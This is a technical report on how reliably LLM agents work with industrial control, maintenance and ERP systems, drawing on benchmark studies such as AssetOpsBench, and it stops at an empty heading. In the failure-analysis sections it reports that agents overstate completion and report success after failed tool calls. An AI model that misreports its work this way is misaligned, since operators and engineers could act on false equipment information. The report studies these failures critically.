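# Reliability risks of LLM agents connected to SCADA, ERP and maintenance systems

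## The systems involved and how an agent reaches them

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, repeatedly picks an action and reads the result until it judges the task done. Engineers have begun to connect such agents to two kinds of systems in factories, power plants and buildings. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Business software keeps records of repairs, stock and purchases. An agent with access to both can find out why a machine runs hot, book the repair and, if given the means, slow the machine down.

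A reliability failure is a wrong or harmful result that no attacker caused. For example, an agent may read a neighbouring machine's sensor instead of the intended one, or turn an order to slow down into a command to speed up. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) reports the second error, which occurred when OpenAI's GPT-5 was told to reduce a motor's speed by 10. Break-ins, and instructions that an outsider hides in a document for the model to find, belong to the separate subject of security, though they can cause the same damage.

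### One pump and the systems around it

This section introduces the equipment using an imaginary cooling-water pump, P-101. The pump drives water through a heat exchanger that keeps a compressor from overheating. A flow meter sits on the outlet pipe, and a vibration sensor sits on the bearing housing because a worn bearing usually shakes for some time before it seizes.

Both instruments send their readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the control logic of a machine or process. The PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, computes and sets its outputs. In a gas turbine controller, each cycle typically takes a few tens of milliseconds (Fu and Gabriel, 2026, *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*). For P-101, the PLC compares the measured flow with a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, and adjusts the motor speed to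 reduce the difference. The same logic contains interlocks, fixed rules that block an action while a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock prevents P-101 from starting while its suction valve is shut. Where a failure could hurt people, plants add a safety instrumented system, which works separately from the PLC and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Here, it stops the compressor if the cooling water fails.

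Operators watch all this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that displays the process and sends it commands. Their screen shows a drawing of the pump, its current flow and vibration, and a field for entering a new flow setpoint. Each number has a tag, the named data point for one measurement, setting or status. A historian, a database of time-stamped plant measurements, stores past values so an engineer can see whether the vibration has risen gradually since spring or jumped last night.

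A separate maintenance system, also sold as CMMS or EAM software, records equipment, faults and maintenance work. Its central document is the work order, which authorises and describes a job. The enterprise resource planning (ERP) system tracks purchasing, stock, production orders and costs. A planner who issues a work order for a new bearing on P-101 checks the ERP system to see whether the storeroom has one.

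Finding out what is wrong with the pump therefore means consulting several programs, and much of the appeal of an agent is that it could consult them all. There is a lot to search. Fu and Gabriel counted 120,742 signals, the named data paths inside the control logic, for one gas power plant with seven controllers.

### Plant levels

Engineers commonly arrange these systems by the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 at the machine to 5 in the corporate network. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies issued in December 2025. The pump column was added for this report.

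| Level | What it contains | For P-101 | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, actuators | Vibration sensor, flow meter, motor | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | SCADA screen | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
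| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Maintenance system, ERP | Language models and agents that improve business processes; analysis of plant and office data together |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant network. A predictive model for P-101 takes in vibration readings and outputs a number, such as the chance of a bearing failure within thirty days, and it can be small enough to run on a controller. A language model takes in text and outputs text, and its makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. When it works on exported data, it uses a copy of the readings sent to the office, and nothing goes back to the pump.

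That division describes common practice in late 2025, but there are already exceptions. The assistant that Fu and Gabriel describe runs on a server inside the power plant, because site policy doesn't allow the data to leave, and it reads from the alarm server and the historian. Hofmann and colleagues connected their agent directly to a PLC. Risk depends less on the level where the model runs than on the levels its tools can reach. A chatbot on an office server acts at level 1 if it has a tool that writes to a PLC.

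### From question to answer

Suppose an operator types, "Vibration on P-101 looks high. Can it wait until the weekend?" The software around the model sends the model this question, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. Each tool is listed with its name, a plain-language description and the arguments it needs.

The model only produces text and does not connect to plant equipment directly. When it needs a reading, it writes a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments that says, in effect, "read tag, P-101 bearing vibration". Ordinary software then executes the request, using a component called an adapter to translate it into a form the equipment accepts.

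On the plant side, the adapter often uses OPC UA, a widespread industrial standard for reading and writing tags and calling machine functions. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes how an OPC UA server publishes a machine's data as a tree of objects, variables and methods, and how a client can start the methods remotely. Every variable has an identifier. On the laboratory rig of Hofmann and colleagues, a Siemens S7-1500 controller with four parameters, the motor speed was "ns=4;i=11" and the temperature "ns=4;i=12". These identifiers don't show which variable they refer to, so the researchers put a dictionary of names, identifiers and data types into the model's instructions. If the model copies the wrong line of the dictionary, its request is still valid but applies to the wrong variable.

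Many developers connect the model to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets models discover and call them. The client software can ask an MCP server at run time which functions it offers, so the model needs no training on a particular plant's tools. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff, 2025) calls an MCP server a "gateway" if it passes calls on to outside equipment, for instance over OPC UA. *IndustriConnect* (2026) applies this pattern to three industrial protocols, with one layer that lists tools for the model and another that translates each call into the protocol's own operations.

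How firmly a rule holds depends on where it sits in this chain. In the design of Vieira da Silva and colleagues, code can enforce a limit on a single function, such as a maximum drill diameter, by returning an error when a call violates it. A rule about the order of steps ("only after drilling") is a sentence in the tool's description, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. For P-101, "open the suction valve before starting the pump" could be such a sentence. The interlock in the PLC would hold even if the model did not follow the sentence.

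The reading, say 7.4 millimetres per second, comes back through the same chain. The software appends it to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then query the historian for the last thirty days, search the maintenance system for earlier bearing work, and eventually write an answer instead of another call. No programmer has fixed that sequence in advance. In a test by Fu and Gabriel, an agent made up to 31 calls per question and occasionally answered without making any.

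This freedom can help an agent recover from errors. In the laboratory of Vieira da Silva and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to find a drilling speed for "stainless steel". The calculation tool returned an error because its table listed only "stainless". The model correctly treated the two names as the same material, and its second attempt succeeded. In a plant with two pumps, P-101A and P-101B, a similar guess could fetch the wrong machine's data without any error message.

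The loop varies between designs. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) uses four stages, "Think, Act, Observe, Finish", for chiller maintenance. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the work among a manager agent that plans, an operator agent that issues the function calls and a third agent that summarises the event log. When Hofmann and colleagues moved from their rig to an industrial spray-coating machine, they shortened the loop to two model runs for each spoken request, one to produce the function calls and one to word the reply.

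### Reading, recording and changing

Tool calls look similar in software, but their consequences differ greatly. Requesting P-101's vibration reading changes nothing in the plant, but a wrong reading can cause harm if someone relies on it. CISA lists unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts among the possible results of false information reaching decision makers.

Creating a business record goes a step further because people act on it. A work order to replace the bearing doesn't control any equipment directly, but it leads a technician to isolate the pump, the storeroom to issue a part, and a buyer to order another. Someone can cancel the order with little loss before this happens, but cancelling it afterwards won't recover the money spent on labour or the time the pump was out of service.

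Calls that change the process, such as a new flow setpoint, a stop command or a switch to the standby pump, act directly on equipment. They can take effect without human intervention, although the PLC still applies its own logic. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture in which physical commands pass through the existing control interfaces and remain subject to interlocks and control limits. These safeguards cover only the conditions that engineers specified, so they accept a setpoint that is within the permitted range but too low for the day's weather.

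The form of a call does not reliably show which of these kinds it belongs to. On the laboratory rig, writing text into a variable changed a text field. On the spray-coating machine, writing "Apply Coating" into a text variable makes the PLC send the robot a job, and the robot moves. The equipment's data model is a better guide, if its builders have marked it properly. The simulated OPC UA machine in *IndustriConnect* has eight sensor variables that a client can only read, six actuator variables that it can also write, and five methods that it can call.

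Process changes belong in a separate category because OT controls physical processes. Office IT can often favour confidentiality and take a suspect system offline while someone investigates. In a plant, going offline has consequences of its own. For example, if P-101 stops, the compressor loses its cooling. Plants therefore put physical safety and availability (keeping the process running and under control) ahead of most other aims. CISA reserves the word "safety" for physical safety and gives dams, wastewater treatment and vehicle traffic as examples of what OT systems control.

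Many actions also cannot be undone. Restoring P-101's old setpoint does not repair a seal that has run dry or recover a batch that overheated in the meantime, and water released into a river cannot be taken back. Later industrial operations depend on the physical outcome of earlier ones, as Ren and colleagues point out, so a local error can spread before anyone revises the plan.

The tool-calling agent in Fu and Gabriel's test took a median of 14.2 seconds per question, and a controller completes several hundred cycles in that time. An agent that slow cannot take over the PLC's task of holding the flow steady, but it can change the target flow, and the PLC will hold the new target whether or not it makes sense.

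### How far deployment had come in 2026

Most published systems are prototypes. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications for *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* and kept 88 that described a concrete application in which a language model or similar model took part in decisions rather than only generating text. They graded each on the nine-step technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to operational use. Sixty-six of the 88 (75.0%) were at steps 4 to 6, between laboratory validation and demonstration, and eight (9.1%) had reached steps 7 to 9. Helping a user was the most frequent purpose, at 30.9% of all purposes recorded, while control made up 10.0%.

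The review counts cloud computing, telecommunications and chip design as industry, so those eight systems are not all in factories. Only 19 of the 88 publications concern production and manufacturing control. The review is also biased towards an undercount because, as Henkel and colleagues acknowledge, companies with a working system often have reasons not to publish it. Their literature search dates from September 2025, before most of the products below. Ren and colleagues, writing later in 2026, still judge that industrial applications "remain at an early stage" and often rely on predefined workflows. Their narrative overview supports this picture but doesn't include a count.

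A prototype described as using a "real plant" may not have controlled it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) concerns a real air-handling test plant that a PLC runs every day, but the four models in its evaluation only performed reading and diagnosis tasks replayed from the plant's records. In a demonstration by Hofmann and colleagues, a spray-coating machine did follow a model's instructions. It coated a wire, cleaned its nozzle and coated again with a higher speed and a greater length. The demonstration involved only one machine, and the study's accuracy figures come from the laboratory rig.

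Vendors also sell agents for maintenance work. *Industrial Maintenance Teams Get Digital Workers*, a May 2026 press release from the maintenance software supplier Ultimo, offers agents for planners, technicians and safety staff. They carry out "non-disruptive actions" alone and pass higher-risk decisions to people. The one named customer, Berkvens Doorsystems, reports that summaries save each team lead 30 to 60 minutes a day. The saving comes from reading data, and Ultimo's own publicity is the source for the figure. IBM's *AI Asset Management*, also vendor publicity, advertises agents inside its Maximo maintenance system.

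Products closer to the control system are less advanced. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in October that they would develop agents that "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with personnel in control of critical decisions. Chemical Processing's trade magazine report *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* also mentions CMPC, a Chilean pulp and paper producer that has used Schneider's existing monitoring system for three years. The agents are meant to build on that system.

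Fu and Gabriel, who work for the turbine maker GE Vernova, give the fullest account of use in running plants. Engineers at two gas power plants consult their assistant after alarms and after trips, which are automatic protective shutdowns. It traces which programmed conditions could have produced a given alarm. Fu and Gabriel also replayed an October 2025 trip that involved a compressor bleed valve. The assistant found the relevant logic, and a separate analysis of historian data showed that the valve had not moved when the command fell from 100 to 40; its reported position stayed near 97.

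This assistant is barely an agent in the sense defined above. The team first built one that chose its own tool calls, then replaced it with fixed query plans. The language model now helps classify questions when simple rules fail, and it explains the results. The assistant has read-only access and cannot write to the control system. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) similarly describes language models in control rooms generally as best suited to a backup role, not to running the plant. It is unknown whether the GE Vernova assistant has shortened investigations or kept the turbines running longer, because the policies that keep plant data on site also cover its usage records.

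## How often agents fail on industrial tasks

Plants rarely publish how often their agents fail, so failure rates come mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For maintenance work, much of the evidence comes from one IBM benchmark. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 141 tasks like those maintenance engineers and site operators face, and the best model completed 65% of them.

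The agents in these tests read recorded data and write answers. They have no connection to running equipment, so a failed task means a wrong or incomplete answer. The benchmark does not measure how much harm such an answer would do in a plant.

### Tasks, agents and scoring

The sensor data come from four chillers, which cool water for a building, and two air-handling units, which condition the air. The dataset includes 2.3 million sensor points at fifteen-minute intervals, about 4,200 work orders and 53 records of known ways the equipment fails. The entries on bearing wear, for example, cover causes such as poor lubrication and early signs such as rising vibration. Patel and colleagues took the data from building management and maintenance software in daily use and kept its defects, including missing values, long flat stretches and work orders that technicians wrote after the event.

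Four specialist agents work on this material. One fetches sensor readings, another looks up failure modes and works out which sensor would reveal them, a third forecasts readings and searches for anomalies, and the fourth writes code to query the work orders. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several. The tasks range from listing the sensors on a machine to forecasting its energy use. In one task, the right response is that no forecast is possible because the chiller is idle.

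The researchers compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In the first, "agents as tools", a coordinating model runs the usual agent loop with the specialists as its tools, for at most ten rounds. In the second, "plan and execute", a model writes the whole plan, usually fewer than five steps, before any data arrive. A reviewing model checks the plan, software passes each step to a specialist, and a final model run summarises the results.

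An agent might be asked which sensor on Chiller 6 would best detect an overheating compressor. A plan written in advance has one step to list the chiller's sensors and another to pick the suitable ones. If the first step returns an empty list, perhaps because of a misspelt site name, the plan has no step for trying again, whereas a coordinator that works round by round can retry.

Each task comes with a description of what a correct run does and returns. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses the task and this description to judge the agent's run on six points: whether the agent completed the task, used the right data, reached a correct result, took the steps in a sensible order, explained itself clearly, and avoided hallucination. Under the judge's instructions, hallucination includes claiming success without having done the work.

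Four domain experts checked the judge, Maverick, on 40 tasks, which gave 240 individual marks. Maverick agreed with the experts on 75% of the marks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse as a judge, with 69% agreement and a kappa of 0.44. Maverick was also one of the seven models under test, so it marked its own runs.

### Completion rates

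GPT-4.1 ranked first when agents served as tools. It completed 65% of the tasks, used the right data in 77% and hallucinated in 6%. In at least 12% of the tasks, it used the right data but didn't finish. The other models were Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral Large and IBM's small Granite 3.3.

When agents had to fix a plan before starting, Mistral Large had the best completion rate, at 46.5%. GPT-4.1 fell to between 38% and 44% on most measures. On tasks for a single specialist, it averaged 2.6 steps, compared with 6.0 when it could decide as it went along. Planning first saved little time, taking about 93 seconds per task instead of 104. That saving does not justify the lost accuracy for a maintenance question that can wait two minutes.

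This result is compatible with the experience of Fu and Gabriel, who replaced a free-running agent at their gas power plants with fixed query plans. Engineers wrote those plans in advance for known types of question, whereas the model in AssetOpsBench writes a new, untested plan for every task.

Giving an agent more freedom can also make it slow. One run with Mistral Large lasted almost five hours because the agent kept calling the same file-reading tool to work through two years of history. A limit of ten rounds did not prevent this, so an agent in a plant would also need a time limit.

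Scores depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. Patel and colleagues removed the worked examples that showed the coordinator how to call each specialist, then repeated 65 of the easier tasks. GPT-4.1's completion rate dropped from 80% to 34%, and Granite's from about 60% to 3%. A plant that gives the same model less detailed instructions could therefore see far worse results than those on the leaderboard. Scores on the single-specialist tasks rose slightly when the researchers added ten irrelevant agents, including one for staff leave policy. They can only guess that the extra agents made the models deliberate more.

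Scores also vary with the equipment. On MetroPT-3, a public data set from the air compressor of a metro train, the score was 26.7%, while on an asset-health data set from a production system it was nearly perfect. The compressor figure may rest on very few tasks. Four successes in 15 tasks would give 26.7%, and *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) lists 15 compressor tasks in the benchmark's expanded public release. Even so, the range is so wide that the 65% for chillers and air-handling units can't be used to predict scores for pumps or turbines.

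Two further sources of error affect the 65%. With 141 tasks, chance gives a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. The judge's mistakes could have a larger effect. If its 75% agreement with the experts also holds for task completion, it misjudges a quarter of the tasks. The true rate would be 40% if all of these errors were undeserved passes and 90% if all were undeserved fails. Errors probably run in both directions, so the extremes are unlikely, but small differences between models on this leaderboard mean little.

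Results on PHMForge, a later benchmark of equipment-health tasks, point to the same weakness. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement involving the judge model reached 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is also perfect. Human experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.82 on the same sample.

### What went wrong in the runs

Patel and colleagues also examined how agents failed, using 881 recorded runs in which agents served as tools. GPT-4.1 read each record and labelled it using 14 failure types from an existing list. It could also describe up to two failures that the list did not cover. It described one in 185 runs and two in 164, for a total of 513 descriptions. Software sorted these into six groups by similarity of wording.

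| Newly described failure | Count | Share of the 513 descriptions | Count per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective recovery from an error | 160 | 31.2% | 18.2 |
| Overstated completion | 122 | 23.8% | 13.8 |
| Superfluous or confusing output | 110 | 21.4% | 12.5 |
| No response to a failed tool | 53 | 10.3% | 6.0 |
| Feedback not taken into account | 41 | 8.0% | 4.7 |
| Wrongly formatted action | 27 | 5.3% | 3.1 |

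Hugging Face's *AssetOpsBench* (2026), a January blog post by the benchmark's team, misreads the third column. It presents 23.8% as the share of the 881 runs in which agents overstated what they had done, but 122 is 23.8% of the 513 descriptions and about 14% of the runs.

Even 14% is only a rough failure rate. It could be too high because one run can contribute two descriptions to the same group. It could also be too low because the count excludes any overstatement that GPT-4.1 had already classified under one of the 14 older types, some of which concern missing or faulty checks of the result. The experts checked the judging of the six scores but did not check these labels. Weaker models also supplied most of the sample, with GPT-4.1 accounting for only 105 of the 881 runs.

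The ranking is still informative. The two largest groups often occur together. A tool returns an error, and the agent fails to work around it but reports success anyway. An engineer who reads that P-101's bearing history shows no earlier faults has no reason to suspect that the search failed. A badly formatted answer is a nuisance, but the reader can see that something is wrong.

### Succeeding every time

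A plant needs an agent to succeed repeatedly. If an agent checks P-101's vibration trend every morning, one correct check is little evidence that it will get through the week without a mistake.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. The better-known Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate ten versions and keep the one that passes the tests. Maintenance often has no such test, and Patel and colleagues chose Pass^k because a retry may not be possible.

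If every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, an agent with a 65% chance of success on each attempt has about a 27% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65).

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which raises the figure. If p is the chance of success on one particular task, pass^k is the average of p to the power k across tasks. For two attempts, the average of p² equals the square of the average p plus the variance, which measures how widely the values of p are spread. Any spread makes the variance positive, so the result exceeds the simple calculation. The same holds for three or more attempts. The result is higher because repeated successes come mostly from easy tasks, where the chance of succeeding every time is only slightly lower than the chance of succeeding once.

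All four cases below have an average of 65% on one attempt.

| How success is spread over the tasks | Chance of three successes in three |
|---|---|
| 65% on every task | 27% |
| 80% on 65 tasks, 52% on the other 76 | 31% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 40% on the other half | 40% |
| Always successful on 65% of tasks, never on the rest | 65% |

The second row uses the benchmark's own results. GPT-4.1 completed 80% of the 65 easier tasks, which implies it completed roughly 52% of the rest if its overall rate is 65%. Difficulty also varies within each group, so the real rate of succeeding three times would be higher than 31%. It cannot exceed 65%, because an agent that succeeds three times must succeed the first time.

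The published scores are not enough to narrow this range, because Patel and colleagues ran each task only once and report Pass^1, the ordinary completion rate. They also set the agent's temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Three runs on identical data would then tend to give the same answer, which would move Pass^3 towards 65%. In a plant, the readings change every day and operators phrase their questions differently, so an agent has more chances to fail at a task it has completed before.

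If an engineer gives the agent three different tasks, picked independently at random from the benchmark, the chance that all three succeed is indeed 27%, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. A job that needs several correct answers in sequence is closer to this case than to a repeated check on one pump.

### Scores on unseen equipment

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a public contest that tested whether an agent's good benchmark score predicts a good result on other machines. The contest ran from September to November 2025, and every entry used Meta's LLaMA-3-70B model. Teams could change either the code and instructions for planning or the code that carries out a given plan. They tuned their entries on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran the best entries on 11 hidden tasks with types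 of equipment the teams had not seen.

The 20 planning entries averaged 54% on the public tasks and 43% on the hidden ones. The order of the teams was moderately similar on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The 13 execution entries had nearly the same average on both sets, 55% on the public tasks and 53% on the hidden ones, but the rank correlation was −0.13. The team that led on the public tasks fell from 73% to 45%, and two teams rose from 45% to 64%.

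These swings amount to only two or three tasks each. The leader went from eight successes out of 11 to five, and the two climbers went from five to seven. An agent that completes 55% of such tasks in the long run would, by chance alone, score below five or above seven in more than a third of tests this small. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues put the plausible range for the correlation between −0.64 and 0.45 and treat the result as suggestive only. The drop in planning scores is the firmer finding. A company that tunes an agent on a handful of its own questions should expect it to do worse on new ones.

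The strongest execution entries in the contest also suggest what helps. They kept the usual agent design and added ordinary software that selected among responses, cleaned up output and supplied a fallback when a step failed. The most common pattern, found in 29% of the execution code that the organisers analysed, was to catch an error and continue with partial results. This may earn points in a contest, but in a plant it is acceptable only if the answer also states which part is missing. Otherwise, the software itself produces the overstated completion described above.

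The January blog post sets the pass mark for real use at 85 points, which none of its four listed models reached. GPT-4.1 came closest with 72.4. The post doesn't explain why it chose 85, and its scores are hard to trace. It attributes them to a community evaluation with more than 300 agents. That number resembles the contest's 300 submission attempts, but all contest entries ran on LLaMA-3-70B. The post also reports an accuracy of 68% for tasks with one agent and 47% for tasks with several, without naming the model. Lower accuracy with several agents is plausible, because information can be lost at each handover.

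### Results for newer models

Patel and colleagues tested an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and six other models of the same generation or older. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by May 2026. The 65% therefore describes what agents could do in the first half of 2025, and current models may well do better.

It is unknown how much better the leading 2026 models do on AssetOpsBench, because no completion scores for them have been found. The project's page still shows a leaderboard of seven models with the note "To be revised (WIP with latest models)". The current version of the benchmark paper adds GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it only compares their plans with reference plans, and a plan can look right but fail when the agent carries it out. In May 2026, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru still gave 65% as the top leaderboard result, although they raised the score of a GPT-4 model to 82–83%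 by having it query a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the equipment.

Other extensions of the benchmark use small or older models. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues collected fourteen of these extensions. In one, researchers ran Google's Gemma 4 26B as the planner on 40 tasks, with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With extended reasoning, hallucinations fell from 12% to 5% and clear answers rose from 61% to 92%, but the agents retrieved the right data no more often. This small test of one model suggests that more reasoning can make a model's answers more convincing without making it better at finding the right measurement. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends the benchmark to electrical transformers and derives its tasks from engineering standards, which should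 make it easier to test new models on unfamiliar equipment.

The closest results for more recent models come from IT operations. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, tested how well agents find the root cause of faults in IT systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 46% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 30%. These figures are not comparable with the 65% for chillers because the tasks differ and the scoring deducts points when an agent names other causes besides the true one. That rule would also make sense for maintenance, because a technician who receives five possible causes for P-101's vibration, one of them correct, still has to inspect the pump. Longer investigations did not guarantee better answers, as Gemini averaged 83 turns and GPT-5.5 averaged 31.

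## Finding and interpreting plant data

An agent must retrieve the right measurement to answer correctly. A historian may hold thousands of tags, and it accepts exact tag names and times rather than plain-language questions. A query with a misspelt tag usually fails, but a query with a valid tag for the wrong measurement returns a normal-looking number.

### From question to query

*ReAct Meets Industrial IoT* (Rayfield, Lin et al., 2025) describes an IBM agent that queries SkySpark, a platform that archives up to ten years of site and sensor data. One example question is "How much power did B002 AHU 2-1-1 use on 6/14/16", where AHU stands for air-handling unit. The agent can call tools that list the sites, the equipment at a site and the sensors on a machine. To fetch readings, it fills in the site, equipment, sensor, start and end fields.

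Those fields leave the question ambiguous. Power is a rate, so the user could want the day's average in kilowatts, its peak, or the energy used in kilowatt-hours. The tool returns a list of readings, so the agent still has to choose a unit and an aggregation (a way to combine the readings into one number). Even the date is clear only because 14 cannot be a month, whereas an American would read 6/7/16 as 7 June and most Europeans would read it as 6 July.

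The table shows how a single wrong choice changes the answer to an operator's question about two imaginary pumps, P-101A and P-101B. The operator asks it on Wednesday, 10 June.

| Choice | Intended | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | P-101A, vibration 7.4 mm/s | P-101B, vibration 2.1 mm/s | A worn bearing looks healthy |
| Tag | Outlet pressure, 6 bar | Inlet pressure, 1.5 bar | The pump seems to have lost pressure |
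| Time range | "Last week", 1 to 7 June | The last seven days, 3 to 10 June | A trip on 2 June is missing |
| Time zone | 20:30 local time, four hours behind UTC | 20:30 UTC, which is 16:30 local time | The agent examines the afternoon instead of the evening |
| Unit | 6 bar, which is 87 psi | 6 psi, which is 0.41 bar | The pressure seems 93% too low |
| Aggregation | Highest vibration in the hour, 12 mm/s | Average for the hour, 3.3 mm/s | A two-minute spike disappears |
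| Kind of quantity | Flow, 120 m³ per hour | Running total, 48,330 m³ | A normal flow seems 400 times too high |

In the aggregation example, the vibration is 3 mm/s for 58 minutes and 12 mm/s for two. The hourly average is (58 × 3 + 2 × 12) / 60 = 3.3 mm/s. If the vibration stays at 3 mm/s for the rest of the day, the daily average is 3.01 mm/s. Asking for the maximum reveals the spike only if the historian stored it. The sensor data in AssetOpsBench have one reading every fifteen minutes. If each reading is a momentary value, a two-minute spike has about a 13% chance of being recorded.

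To turn a running total into a rate, software subtracts two readings and divides by the time between them. If the meter on P-101A showed 48,210 m³ an hour ago and shows 48,330 m³ now, the flow averaged 120 m³ per hour. Software that adds up rates to get a total must first multiply each reading by the time it covers. If it just adds four quarter-hourly readings of 100 kW, it gets 400, but the machine used only 100 kWh in that hour.

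Rayfield and colleagues found several of these errors in their tests. Models misinterpreted "last week", failed to match sensor names exactly and invented tools or parameters. Adding 17 worked examples raised the number of hand-written questions that Meta's Llama 3 405B completed from five to 18 out of 20. Repeated review also helped. Mistral Large completed 101 of 164 machine-written questions in the first round and 161 after further rounds in which other model runs criticised its work.

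However, the reviewer that marked those 161 questions "Accomplished" was also a language model. It was given the question, the agent's steps and the answer, but no independent record of the correct value. Rayfield and colleagues acknowledge that the equipment, sensor, dates and values also need checking, but they were able to check these only for a restricted set of machines. The 98% therefore measures how often another model approved the agent's work. Such a review could miss a misread unit or a shifted time zone.

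In a sample run in Patel and colleagues' AssetOpsBench paper, the agent asks for two chilled-water temperatures between 20:30 and 23:30 on 14 July 2016, but the reply gives dates from 26 March to 2 April 2025. The reply also reports 25 readings, which fits the original request, because two sensors read every fifteen minutes produce 24 to 26 readings in three hours and more than 1,300 in a week. The dates may therefore be an editing slip in the paper. Either way, ordinary software can compare the dates in a reply with those requested and reject the reply if they differ.

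### A forecast for a chiller that was off

Scenario 507 in AssetOpsBench tests whether an agent that retrieves the right data also interprets them correctly. The user asks how much energy Chiller 9 at the MAIN site will use in the week of 27 April 2020.

The agent has to find the chiller, work out that "energy consumption" corresponds to the power input sensor, and retrieve that sensor's history. The readings are all 0.0 from 20 to 25 April because the chiller was not running. In the expected answer, the agent names the equipment, site, period and sensor, then explains that it could not make a forecast because the data are insufficient.

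A forecast can be wrong without any step producing an error. If a chiller's power history shows six days of zeros, a forecasting model can accept them and return another zero, which looks like a real forecast. Zero would be correct if the chiller stayed off, but if operators restarted it on Monday and it drew 200 kW all week, it would use 33,600 kWh. The power history doesn't show when operators plan to restart the chiller, so the useful answer is that it was off and the forecast depends on the operating schedule.

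A reading of zero can also come from a failed sensor. An agent could check the chiller's water flow or running status before concluding that the machine was off.

The expected answer is also flawed because it requires the judge to confirm that the agent retrieved data from the week of 27 April, although the decisive readings come from the week before. A judge that follows this wording literally could mark down an agent that looked at the right week.

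### Counting records and tracing relations

Some questions require many records rather than one tag. To answer "How many events did chiller CWC04009 have in 2019?", a model that reads the records directly must find every record for that chiller, interpret each date and keep count. The benchmark's data include 6,256 events, and skipping a single matching record makes the answer wrong without any visible sign.

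The question "Which sensors can detect overheating?" is also difficult, because no field connects the file that describes the failure to the file that lists the sensors. The model has to infer the connection from the names. Engineers call records without such links "flat".

In their May 2026 study, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru turned the benchmark's files into a knowledge graph. Each chiller, sensor, failure type and event became a node, and named links connected related nodes, such as a sensor and the failures it detects. The graph had 12,647 nodes, most of them event records, but covered only 11 chillers.

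The language model now received a description of the node types, links and properties instead of the records. It used this to write a query in Cypher, a language for searching graphs. The database ran the query and the model put the result into words. If the query failed, the model received the error message and could try once more.

The database accurately counts whatever the query selects, even if the query is wrong. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's sample query for the 2019 question counts the chiller's events without restricting the year, so as printed it would return the total for all years. They may have shortened the query for publication, but a model could leave out the same condition, and the database would not raise an error.

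On 139 of the benchmark's tasks, the graph system passed 82% with GPT-4 and 83% with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, compared with a published 65% for an agent working from documents. A version with no language model passed 137 tasks, using rules that programmers wrote to recognise each type of question and run a prepared response. In the workshop version of the study, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru explain that only 86 of the rule-based version's 139 answers came from a graph query, while the other 53 came from engineering knowledge written into the program.

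The study's largest result, 467 passes in 467 tasks, also comes from programmed responses without a language model. The tasks cover 26 types of equipment, and the average score was 0.848. This result does not measure how well an agent would write the queries.

A pass in this test could also mean little. All 75 equipment-health tasks passed, including predictions of remaining life. Yet Mandarapu and Kunkunuru state that the graph supplies only background for these predictions, which need an analytical model. All 88 tasks about which sensors reveal which failures also passed. When a language model graded a different method's answers to the same 88 tasks, 72 passed (81.8%).

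In that method, a language model fills gaps in the graph. If the graph has no electric motor, the model writes a list of motor failures and the sensors that reveal them. The database labels each new entry "LLM-derived". Without the label, a later query would return the model's guess as if it were plant data.

### What produced the improvement

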